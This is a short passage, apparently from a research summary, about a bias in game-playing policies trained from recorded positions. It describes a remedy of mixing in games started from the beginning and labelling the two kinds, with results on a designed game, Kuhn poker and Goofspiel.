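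Their remedy is to start half the training games from the beginning and tell the players which kind they are in. The policy can then learn different behaviour for each kind, while still using the skills it learned from the recorded positions. In tests, the players are always told that the game started from the beginning. The remedy greatly reduced the bias in the game designed to show it. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little sign of bias even when all the training games started from recorded positions.
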